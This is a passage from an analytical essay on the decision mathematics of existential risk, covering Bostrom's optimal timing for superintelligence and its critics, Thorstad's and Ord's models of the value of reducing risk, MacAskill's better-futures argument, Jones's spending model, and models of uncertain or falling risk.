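The best launch date also varies between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Giving extra weight to those who are worst off generally favours an earlier launch. But if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, people could wait longer with less risk of dying first.

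Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways an attempted pause could do harm, such as moving AI development into secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only the well-being of people alive today and mostly ignores what those people want. He believes that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but the objection doesn't need an exact figure. Bostrom takes his curve for the value of extra years from health economics studies, which didn't involve people choosing whether to risk the whole world.

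Häggström also criticises the paper for saying nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. A higher average life expectancy doesn't settle whether a few people may risk everyone else's lives, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on a patient who refuses.

He calls Bostrom's statement that he is leaving future generations for later work "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the conclusions while still influencing policy. Bostrom answered similar complaints in the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it could have one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share the decision. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had examined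 the interests of future generations in the same way, in isolation.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that p could also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. The same arithmetic then permits a technology that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and gives the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because a surviving 3% could rebuild. So if it is unacceptable to kill 97% of people for this benefit, it should also be unacceptable to take a 97% risk of extinction for it.

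Bostrom replies that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are equal, and that a lottery of this kind leaves some people with vastly more than others. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they come from outside the calculation. The problem also arises beyond the simplest model. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch, judged by life expectancy alone, is when the risk is still 32%.

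Some critics in the *Optimal timing for superintelligence* discussion argue that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used the AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

The most consequential omission is future generations. One critic in the discussion argued that leaving them out decides the answer in advance, because a calculation that ignores everyone born later will favour risking their existence so that people alive now can live longer. Bostrom replied that governments also spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. The critic accepted this, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if they never exist.

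Even a small concern for them changes the result. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, and a year of a future person's life counts for only 1% as much as a year of a living person's. For each person alive today, the future is then worth 10,000 years. Launching superintelligence puts those at risk as well, so the condition becomes

(1 − p) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000,

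and the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 12%. At full weight, it is about 0.14%.

This calculation assumes that humanity is safe without superintelligence. If humanity faces other dangers that a well-designed AI could remove, future generations also have something to gain from a launch. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Future generations also lose less than existing people by waiting for a safer system. Bostrom (2003) showed that if only the long-term future mattered, even a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

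## What reducing the risk is worth, compared with improving life

Parfit thought extinction was especially bad because it would prevent a long future. A constant risk weakens the argument that, for this reason, even a tiny reduction in this century's risk might be more valuable than anything else people could do, because whoever survives this century faces the same danger in the next.

### One extra century

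Suppose people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, while the risk in every later century stays at r. If they survive this century, they get its utility, u, and then face a future with the total expected utility derived earlier, u(1 − r)/r. Survival is therefore worth

u + u(1 − r)/r = u/r.

The measure raises the chance of survival by fr, so its value is

fr × u/r = fu.

The formula no longer includes the risk, so halving the risk is worth the same whether it is high or low. At a 20% risk, halving it removes ten percentage points and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. At a 2% risk, halving it removes only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Ord, who first worked this out, concluded that there is "no sweet spot" between a short future and a risk too small to reduce by much.

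Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one extra century, because people would get this century for certain and begin the next in the same position as they are in now.

Sittler at one point puts the gain from halving a 1% risk at fifty centuries. That would be the value of removing fifty percentage points of risk, but halving a 1% risk removes only half a point. His later formula gives the correct answer of half a century. He also reports Ord's view that this benefit is roughly proportionate to the cost, since halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or accepting much stricter surveillance.

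Much larger estimates often come from multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of humanity reaching its full potential. If that potential is worth 10,000 centuries, removing one percentage point of risk this century seems to be worth 100 centuries. But at a constant 20% risk per century, the correct figure is 0.05 centuries, because humanity would probably not last much longer even if it survived this century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring this background risk as one of the mistakes that inflate the value of prevention. Another is confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk.

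A single century with eight billion people still contains 800 billion years of life, so removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth eight billion of those years. Removing a trillionth is worth less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

### Absolute and lasting reductions

Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so it might be fairer to compare reductions of the same number of percentage points. If f is now the amount subtracted from r, instead of a fraction of r, the reduction is worth fu/r. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth a twentieth of a century at a 20% risk and half a century at 2%. Since f can't exceed r, the reduction is still worth at most one extra century.

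The right comparison depends on how much effort it takes to reduce the risk. When the risk is higher, a given effort to reduce it is worth more only if it removes a larger share of the risk. This could happen if people had neglected the danger and the easiest precautions were still available.

Some measures might also protect later centuries. Total expected utility, u(1 − r)/r, can be written as u/r − u. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century changes the first term to u/((1 − f)r), so the gain is

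f/(1 − f) × u/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth 1/9 × 5, or five ninths of a century. The table gives the value, in centuries, of four measures.

| Risk per century | 10% of this century's risk | 0.1 percentage points this century | 10% of the risk in every century | 90% of the risk in every century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 45 |
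| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 111 | 9,000 |

Removing the risk completely for N centuries is worth N centuries. Removing it for ever would have infinite value, but *High risk, low reward* identifies no proposal that could do so. It also questions whether institutions founded today could still reduce the risk millions of years from now.

### When later centuries are worth more

A measure that works only this century multiplies the chance of reaching every later century by the same factor. If S is total expected utility before the measure, the gain is

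f × r/(1 − r) × S.

This holds however utility changes over time. The fraction r/(1 − r) is the odds of catastrophe, which also determine break-even growth. When u is constant, S contains the reciprocal, (1 − r)/r, so the risk cancels out. When utility grows, S is larger and the risk no longer cancels.

Thorstad considers a future in which century t is worth t times as much as the first, and another in which it is worth t² times as much. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fu/r in the first case and fu(2 − r)/r² in the second. The table shows the value of removing 10% of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value. The last row applies the same calculation to cubic growth.

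| Growth of utility | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the value of prevention at every level of risk, but far more when the risk is low. With quadratic growth, the same 10% reduction is worth about 11,000 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

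In an online discussion, Thorstad suggested that the case against astronomical value might survive even if utility grew with the fourth or fifth power of time. At a 20% risk, removing a tenth of that risk would then be worth about 1,100 times as much as the present century with fourth-power growth and 24,000 times as much with fifth-power growth, and at least the second figure is hard to call modest.

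Sittler also considers growth that exactly offsets the risk. Every century then has the same expected utility, u(1 − r), and over the next n centuries the gain is

f × r × u × n.

The benefit now rises in proportion to the horizon. Halving a 10% risk is worth three quarters of a century over 15 centuries, five centuries over 100, and 50 over 1,000. (Sittler's own figure for the 15-century case is over eight centuries, because a factor of r is missing. With it restored, his timing gives five sixths of a century.)

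In this case, prevention is more valuable when the risk is higher, because higher risk comes with faster growth. Faster growth means that people who survive the century can expect a better future.

### Does a high risk make prevention less valuable?

Thorstad uses these models to argue that a very high risk this century, say 20%, undermines the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease, because a high risk leaves little future to save. People often believe both that the risk is this high and that reducing it is this valuable, and they usually take the first belief as support for the second. The argument accepts expected utility theory and counts future people fully, so opponents cannot answer it by rejecting a discount rate or an unusual view of ethics.

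The conclusion depends most on the assumption that later centuries are as dangerous as this one. If this century's risk is r₁ and the risk in every later century is r, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

f × r₁ × u/r.

The measure is less valuable only if the later risk is higher. Someone can therefore accept Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century and still avoid Thorstad's conclusion by accepting the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present era.

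Another premise is that utility grows gradually from its present level. One critic in the online discussion objected that civilisation uses such a tiny part of the Sun's energy that a later century could be worth a billion times as much as this one. Suppose every century after this one is worth K times as much. The gain is then

fu(r + K(1 − r)).

If K is a billion, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 80 million present centuries, even if the 20% risk returns every century after. Removing a tenth of a 2% risk is worth 98 million, so the level of risk makes little difference to the value. Thorstad replied that a vast future still counts for less if people are unlikely to reach it, and acknowledged not having modelled growth that rises steeply and then levels off.

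A high risk today is not enough to make prevention a poor investment. Thorstad's argument also depends on the danger persisting, the measure lowering the risk only briefly, and the value of a century not rising sharply early on.

### Changing risks and measures that last

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* relaxes several of these assumptions at once. Its model uses yearly periods, lets both risk and utility change over time, and allows a measure's effect to last anywhere from one year to forever.

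In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for the next century (20% in total) and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years raises the expected number of years survived over 10,000 years from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, the same measure would add only about 2.5 years.

Muñoz Morán then compares 20 combinations of risk and growth. For some of these, the table shows the value of removing a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The values are in years of life at the world's present size and quality. "Two great filters" means two dangerous eras, each followed by a safer one. Under logistic growth, utility rises rapidly and then levels off at a cap.

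| Path of the risk | Constant utility | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| High, then low | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Falling gradually | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest value is about four hours, and the largest is about a hundred million times greater. The largest values require both falling risk and rising utility. A second dangerous era reduces the value by only about a fifth, which is surprisingly little. These results depend on the chosen settings, and a longer or deadlier second era would reduce the value more.

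Each extra year that a measure's effect lasts is worth less than the one before, because people are less likely to be around for it. With constant risk and utility, a measure that lasts 2,000 years is worth about 89 times as much as one that lasts five, although it lasts 400 times as long. Muñoz Morán doubts that most effects would last even 50 years. New governments may reverse them, new technologies may make them irrelevant, and someone else might have taken the same measure a little later anyway.

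Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of this work, concludes that prevention has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions. This is a fair reading of the table, but it doesn't show that those scenarios are unlikely.

### How much improvement matches a reduction in risk

An alternative to making the future likelier is to make it better. If people permanently raise u by 1%, total expected utility also rises by 1%, so the improvement is worth

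0.01u(1 − r)/r.

At a 1% risk per century, the improvement is worth 0.99 centuries, almost as much as removing all of this century's risk. At a 20% risk, it is worth only 0.04 centuries, a twenty-fifth as much as removing this century's risk, because a constant high risk leaves little time to enjoy the improvement.

| Risk per century | Value of a permanent 1% improvement (centuries) | Permanent improvement worth as much as removing all of this century's risk |
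|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.01% |
| 1/6 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 100% |

The last column shows break-even growth applied once. Removing this century's risk, r, multiplies expected utility in every century by 1/(1 − r). The matching improvement does the same if it raises utility by the same percentage in every century, so the two are worth the same whatever the later risk and growth.

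This comparison is between a reduction in risk that lasts one century and an improvement that lasts for ever. If both last one century, removing 1% of the risk is worth 0.01u and a 1% improvement is worth 0.01u(1 − r), which is nearly the same when the risk is low. If both last for ever, reducing the risk is worth modestly more. At a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a quarter in every century is worth 1.67u, while making life a quarter better in every century is worth u.

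An improvement that fades is worth less than one that lasts. Suppose a 1% improvement loses a tenth of its remaining effect each century. At a 1% risk, its value falls from 0.99 centuries to 0.09. At a 20% risk, it falls only from 0.04 to 0.03, because most of the benefit would have come early anyway.

### MacAskill's case for better futures

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the future deserves about as much attention as ensuring that humanity has one. His essay *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) assumes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, and that if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value.

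Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would match removing all the risk. This is the 25% improvement in the table for a 20% risk.

The supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), assumes that nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance affects the value of reducing the risk and of improving life equally, so it doesn't alter the comparison. With other plausible figures for survival and quality, closing the gap in quality is worth between 1.9 and 9,801 times as much as removing the risk.

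These ratios depend on how much better life could become. If utility follows Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, higher consumption can raise it by at most a sixth above today's level, so consumption alone could never bring the 25% improvement. MacAskill's tenfold improvement would then have to come from more people, or from kinds of value that this measure of consumption leaves out.

The supplement also challenges the assumption that the risk of catastrophe is unrelated to the quality of the future. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk and a future worth 19% of the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save has an expected value of only 1.9% of the best, not the 10% average.

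Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) questions whether human extinction would leave nothing of value. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as humanity's, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. Utility after the catastrophe would then rise above zero, but only after a very long gap.

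The main objection to his approach is that the effects of improvements will fade over time, while extinction is permanent. Thorstad doubts that safety institutions can last for millions of years, and this doubt applies equally to institutions meant to improve life. Preventing extinction this century doesn't require such a lasting institution, because the survivors would carry on without one.

MacAskill replies that values have changed so much in the past partly because rulers die and cannot choose what their successors will want. Advanced AI could remove these limits. For example, a government could have an AI enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about the future's value, mostly through changes other than extinction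 or AI takeover.

Lasting effects can also be harmful. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that people could shape the distant future but finds no evidence that they could predictably improve it. If people became immortal, for example, they might entrench bad values or grow much wiser. An institution strong enough to keep life good for ever could presumably also keep the risk low for ever. By the calculation above, permanently reducing the risk is worth slightly more than permanently improving life by the same percentage.

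MacAskill and his co-author, the economist Philip Trammell, also regard the difficulty of making progress as the weakest part of their case. They guess that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. This could mean that good opportunities remain, or that few people want what such work offers. The 36-fold ratio compares only complete solutions, but someone choosing between the two kinds of work needs to know how much a given effort would achieve.

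### What people would pay to protect themselves

Prevention can be worth a lot even to people who don't care about later centuries. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, again values a life at $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

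In the model, AI poses a single risk of extinction ten years from now, and people choose what share of their income to spend on reducing it. They weigh the consumption they give up against the extra chance of living out their lives. The best share depends on the size of the risk, the value of life and how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main case the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%.

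Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Halving the value placed on life reduces the share to 8.3%. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the share would be 5.9%. In 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of them.

A higher risk leads to more spending in this model, unlike in Thorstad's, because the danger comes only once. Even a recurring danger would make little difference to people who care only about themselves, because a risk of 20% per century lowers the expected value of the next 40 years of life by only about 4%.

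However, the spending figures are inconsistent with the value Jones puts on safety. In the main case, removing all the avoidable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The formula compares the benefit with one year of spending, although the spending must continue for ten. The last column below counts all ten years.

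| Case | Best yearly spending by Jones's formula | With all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | nothing |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | nothing |
| 1% risk, also counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost counted, selfish people should spend nothing until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is also too high. Large spending is still justified if the risk is much higher than 1%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5% or 10%, though not specifically for the next ten years.

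Every row relies on an assumption about how much risk the money would remove, and the first precautions could be far cheaper than in the model. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. Over ten years this would cost each American about $3,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points.

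## When the risk is unknown or falls over time

Most of the calculations so far assume a single known value of r, but nobody knows the value. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century is more than 16 times Ng's upper limit for extinction. The simplest way to allow for this uncertainty is to treat the risk as constant but unknown. Suppose the risk is either 10% in every century or 0.1% in every century, and the two are equally likely.

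If a world is equally likely to face a 10% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century, the chance of catastrophe in the first century is the average, 5.05%. That figure is too high for later centuries, because dangerous worlds are less likely to survive. Out of 500 dangerous worlds and 500 safer ones, about three dangerous worlds and 476 safer ones would remain after 50 centuries. Anyone alive then is almost certainly in a safer world, and should put the risk in the next century at about 0.15%.

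The table follows this effective risk, which is the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each is given survival so far.

| Centuries survived | Chance that the risk is 10% | Effective risk in the next century | Break-even growth | Chance, as of today, of surviving this long | The same chance if the risk were known to be 5.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% | 5.3% | 100% | 100% |
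| 10 | 26% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 55% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 48% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 45% | 0.6% |

The effective risk in the example falls only because the dangerous worlds are less likely to survive, not because any world becomes safer. Survival is therefore evidence of a low risk, just as each safe crossing is evidence that the suspect bridge is sound. This means that the centuries are independent only for someone who knows r. For someone who doesn't, the chance of surviving two centuries is the average of 0.9² and 0.999², or 90.4%, whereas multiplying the one-century chance of 94.95% by itself gives 90.2%. The difference is small over two centuries, but over a hundred, averaging gives 45% and multiplying gives 0.6%.

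Expected utility therefore falls more slowly than geometrically, and the growth rate needed to offset the risk declines over time. If utility grows by 1% per century, expected utility falls by about a third over the first 23 centuries and then starts to rise. If the risk were known to be 5.05% per century, expected utility would keep falling despite the same growth.

Doubt about the risk also makes the future more valuable. With constant utility, total expected utility is 9 centuries' worth at a 10% risk and 999 at 0.1%, so if the two risks are equally likely, the average is 504. If the risk were known to be 5.05%, the average of the two, the total would be less than 19. Nearly all of the 504 comes from the possibility that the risk is low. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk is 10%, and gives the other 1% to a risk of 0.1%, should value the future at about 19 centuries' worth, about twice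 as much as someone who is certain of 10%.

This doesn't make the present century safer, since people today still face a 5.05% risk and cannot use evidence that only their descendants will have. It also doesn't change the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk, which is the same at every constant r. But a measure that removes a fixed 0.05 percentage points is worth about a quarter of a century, about 25 times what it would be worth at a known risk of 5.05%.

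### Weitzman's discount rates and Sozou's hazard rates

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in 1998 for a planner who does not know which constant discount rate is correct. Such a planner should average the weights that the possible rates give to a future year, not the rates. If 1% and 7% a year are equally likely, the average rate is 4%, but the average weight of a benefit 100 years away corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, and at 500 years to 1.1%. For more distant years, the corresponding rate gets closer to the lowest possible rate.

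Peter Sozou applied similar reasoning to unknown hazard rates in the same year. As *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post about his work, explains, he assumed that the hazard rate could be any positive number, with high rates less likely than low ones according to an exponential distribution. If the average rate is k, the chance of surviving to time t is

1/(1 + kt).

If k is one in six per century, the chance of surviving 10 centuries is 38%, compared with 19% if the rate were known to be one in six. For 100 centuries, the chance is 5.7%, compared with about 6 in 100 million.

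Linear growth is enough to offset the decline here, although it cannot offset a known constant risk indefinitely. If utility rises in proportion to 1 + kt, the growth exactly cancels the decline. This result depends heavily on the chosen distribution, which gives some weight to rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate were at least 0.1% per century, the decline would eventually become geometric again, and linear growth would no longer offset it.

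### How long a difference lasts

Events other than extinction could also cancel the effects of people's attempts to influence the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) asks whether this possibility defeats longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics might slightly raise the chance that a civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

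Two kinds of event could later cancel the benefit of the research. A war or plague could destroy the civilisation it had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere, so a civilisation would exist anyway. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events". The rate at which the benefit is cancelled is the sum of the rates of the two kinds of event. In the earlier model of collapse and recovery, with a 1% chance of collapse and a 2% chance of recovery per period, the difference between starting intact and starting collapsed shrinks by 3% per period.

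If nullifying events occur at a rate of 0.01% a year, saving an Earth-bound civilisation of eight billion people makes a difference for 10,000 years on average, which is worth 80 trillion years of healthy life. To match the health programmes, the research must raise the chance of survival by one in eight billion, which is equivalent to a cost of $80 trillion per percentage point. At a rate of 1% a year, the research would be the better choice only if a percentage point cost less than $800 billion.

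Tarsney's other model has people settling the stars, so that value grows with the cube of time. If value is proportional to t³ and the rate of nullifying events is r, the value of making a difference is proportional to

6/r⁴.

If the rate is ten times lower, the difference is worth ten times as much on Earth, but 10,000 times as much with cubic growth in space. Uncertainty about the rate therefore greatly affects the expected value of the research. A 1% chance that the rate is a hundred times lower than the best estimate would double that value on Earth. With cubic growth, it would multiply the value by about a million, and almost all of the value would come from that 1% chance.

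Tarsney's verdict is therefore mixed. The case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, and accounting for uncertainty makes it more robust. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and many people doubt that such probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad objects to the growth in value that such estimates assume, and lists neglecting population dynamics as one of the mistakes. Large estimates of the future's value usually assume that people will multiply until they fill whatever space they can reach, but falling birth rates make this doubtful. If settlers had small families too, the settled region could grow with the cube of time while the population stayed level or shrank. The value of a lasting difference would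 then be proportional to 1/r, as it is on Earth.

The objection makes cubic growth less likely but doesn't rule it out. For someone who maximises expected value, a small remaining probability could still outweigh everything else, so the doubt about tiny probabilities applies here too.

### When the risks add up to a finite sum

An unknown constant risk only looks as if it falls. If the risk really falls, humanity may have a chance of surviving for ever, which no constant risk allows. For a small risk r, the chance of survival 1 − r is close to e^(−r), so the chance of surviving a long series of risks is roughly

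e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)).

The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever stays above zero if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all periods is finite. If the sum grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero, even if the risk itself approaches zero.

Suppose the risk this century is one in six. The table compares four paths from there, where t is the number of the century.

| Path of the risk | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10 million centuries | For ever |
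|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1/6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | practically none | none |
| Falls as 1/t | 60% | 41% | 6% | none |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Falls as 1/t² | 76% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the risk halves each century, the risks sum to only one third, and half of that comes from the first century. If it instead falls as 1/t, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that humanity would have a 6% chance of lasting a billion years.

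A finite sum also limits how much improvement is necessary. On the halving path, the chance of surviving for ever is about 0.70, so utility needs to rise by only 42% in total to keep expected utility at today's level for ever (1/0.70 is about 1.42). Growth in consumption alone could not achieve this if utility follows Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, because utility could then rise by at most a sixth. That would be enough only if the chance of surviving for ever were at least 6/7.

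The long-run risk may never reach zero. People cannot forget how to build nuclear weapons, and later inventions could add other lasting dangers. If the risk halved each century but stopped falling at 0.01%, catastrophe would again be certain eventually. Humanity would still last about 7,000 centuries on average, compared with five at a constant risk of one in six. For most purposes, the level at which the risk stops falling matters more than whether humanity could survive forever.

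### Whether humanity is in a time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the time of perils its name. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Sagan imagines civilisations on many planets discovering science and with it the power to destroy themselves. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others perish. Ord sees the present in a similar way and calls it the Precipice. He thinks a risk as high as today's cannot last many centuries, because humanity will either bring it under control or succumb to it.

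That argument shows that a period of very high risk is likely to be short, but not how it will end. Thorstad works out what the hypothesis would have to say in order to make prevention astronomically valuable. Let the risk be r for N centuries and much lower afterwards, and let V be the value of the safe future for people who reach it. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fu(1 − (1 − r)^N) + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V.

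The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never worth more than one century. The rest of the value depends on V and on the chance of surviving long enough to reach it. The table applies this formula with a 20% risk during the time of perils and gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
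|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.88 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The measure has a large value only if the time of perils is short and the risk after it is very low. Even a fall from 20% to 1% within a century would make the measure worth only two centuries. Arguments for a large value therefore depend on a quite specific hypothesis, that the risk will fall to a hundredth or a thousandth of its present level within a few centuries and stay there.

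Assuming a known, constant risk requires extraordinary confidence about the distant future. If the risk is 1% per century, the chance of surviving for a billion years is about 1 in 10^43,648. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 dissertation that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will not last that long. Nobody understands the distant future well enough to justify such low odds. A person who gives even a small probability to a falling risk will estimate a far higher chance of survival.

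Beckstead's point is about how sure people can be, and it doesn't explain why the risk would fall. Much depends on whether the danger comes from a few causes, which people might deal with one by one, or from what Sittler describes as a bottomless urn of inventions. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics look like the first case, since people can already name them and work on them. But a person in 1900 would have named neither, which suggests that new inventions will keep adding dangers, as in the urn.

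Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Its supporters often hope that people will lower the risk by growing wiser or spreading to other planets. Greater wisdom would have to come quickly and cut the risk by a factor of a hundred or more, which is a lot to expect from a trait nobody knows how to measure. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a hostile AI could follow people to Mars, and self-sufficient settlements may take longer to build than the time given in the table.

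According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is an economic one. As societies grow richer they care more about safety, so the risk may rise and then fall, as pollution does in industrialising countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. He objects that Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of this curve ties the risk to consumption. If the worst dangers come from new technology instead, consuming less might do little to reduce them.

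For people who maximise expected value, though, a fall in risk can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. If the risk stays at 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries, but if the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, the same measure is worth 200. Someone who gives the second case a 5% chance should value the measure at about ten centuries. They would value it at only 0.2 centuries if they put the chance at one in 2,000, but such high confidence that the risk will never fall is as hard to defend as high confidence that it will.

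### Why standing still is not safe

Thorstad criticised the model in an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt it so that the danger comes directly from technology, and they believe they have answered his criticism. They also ask whether people who want humanity to survive should slow technology down.

Their answer depends on where the risk comes from. State risk comes from living with existing technology, such as nuclear arsenals, and builds up with every year people spend at that stage. Transition risk comes from the step to something new, such as the first test of an unfamiliar device, and builds up with each step.

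With state risk alone, the total risk is the yearly risk at each stage of technology times the years spent there, added up over all the stages. Suppose a world passes through three stages with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.2%, spends 50 years in each, and then reaches safety. The yearly risks add up to 0.30, so the chance of surviving all three stages is e^(−0.30), or 74%. If the world moves through the stages twice as fast, the sum is 0.15 and the chance of survival is 86%.

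A world that stops at the first stage avoids the worst years but continues to face the 0.1% risk indefinitely. For the first 300 years it is at least as likely to have survived as the world that keeps moving. After that it is less likely, and its chance of survival falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk would probably drop, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again. If this happened often enough, a catastrophe would be almost inevitable.

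If no safe stage lies ahead, catastrophe will eventually happen whether progress is fast or slow. But faster progress can bring it sooner, which matters to anyone who would rather have a thousand more years than a hundred.

### How wealth can buy safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model, later stages become safe because people give up consumption to reduce the risk. Society can consume everything its technology allows, or consume a smaller share and accept bans, slower methods and spending on protection. In their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving the share consumed cuts the risk to a quarter.

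Suppose technology doubles and society spends all of the gain on safety. Consumption stays the same, because people now consume half of twice as much. The technology doubles the risk and the restraint divides it by four, so the risk halves. If restraint could not outweigh the added danger, people could stay safe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. Thorstad's doubt about whether money can make technology safe is therefore a doubt about whether restraint can outweigh that danger.

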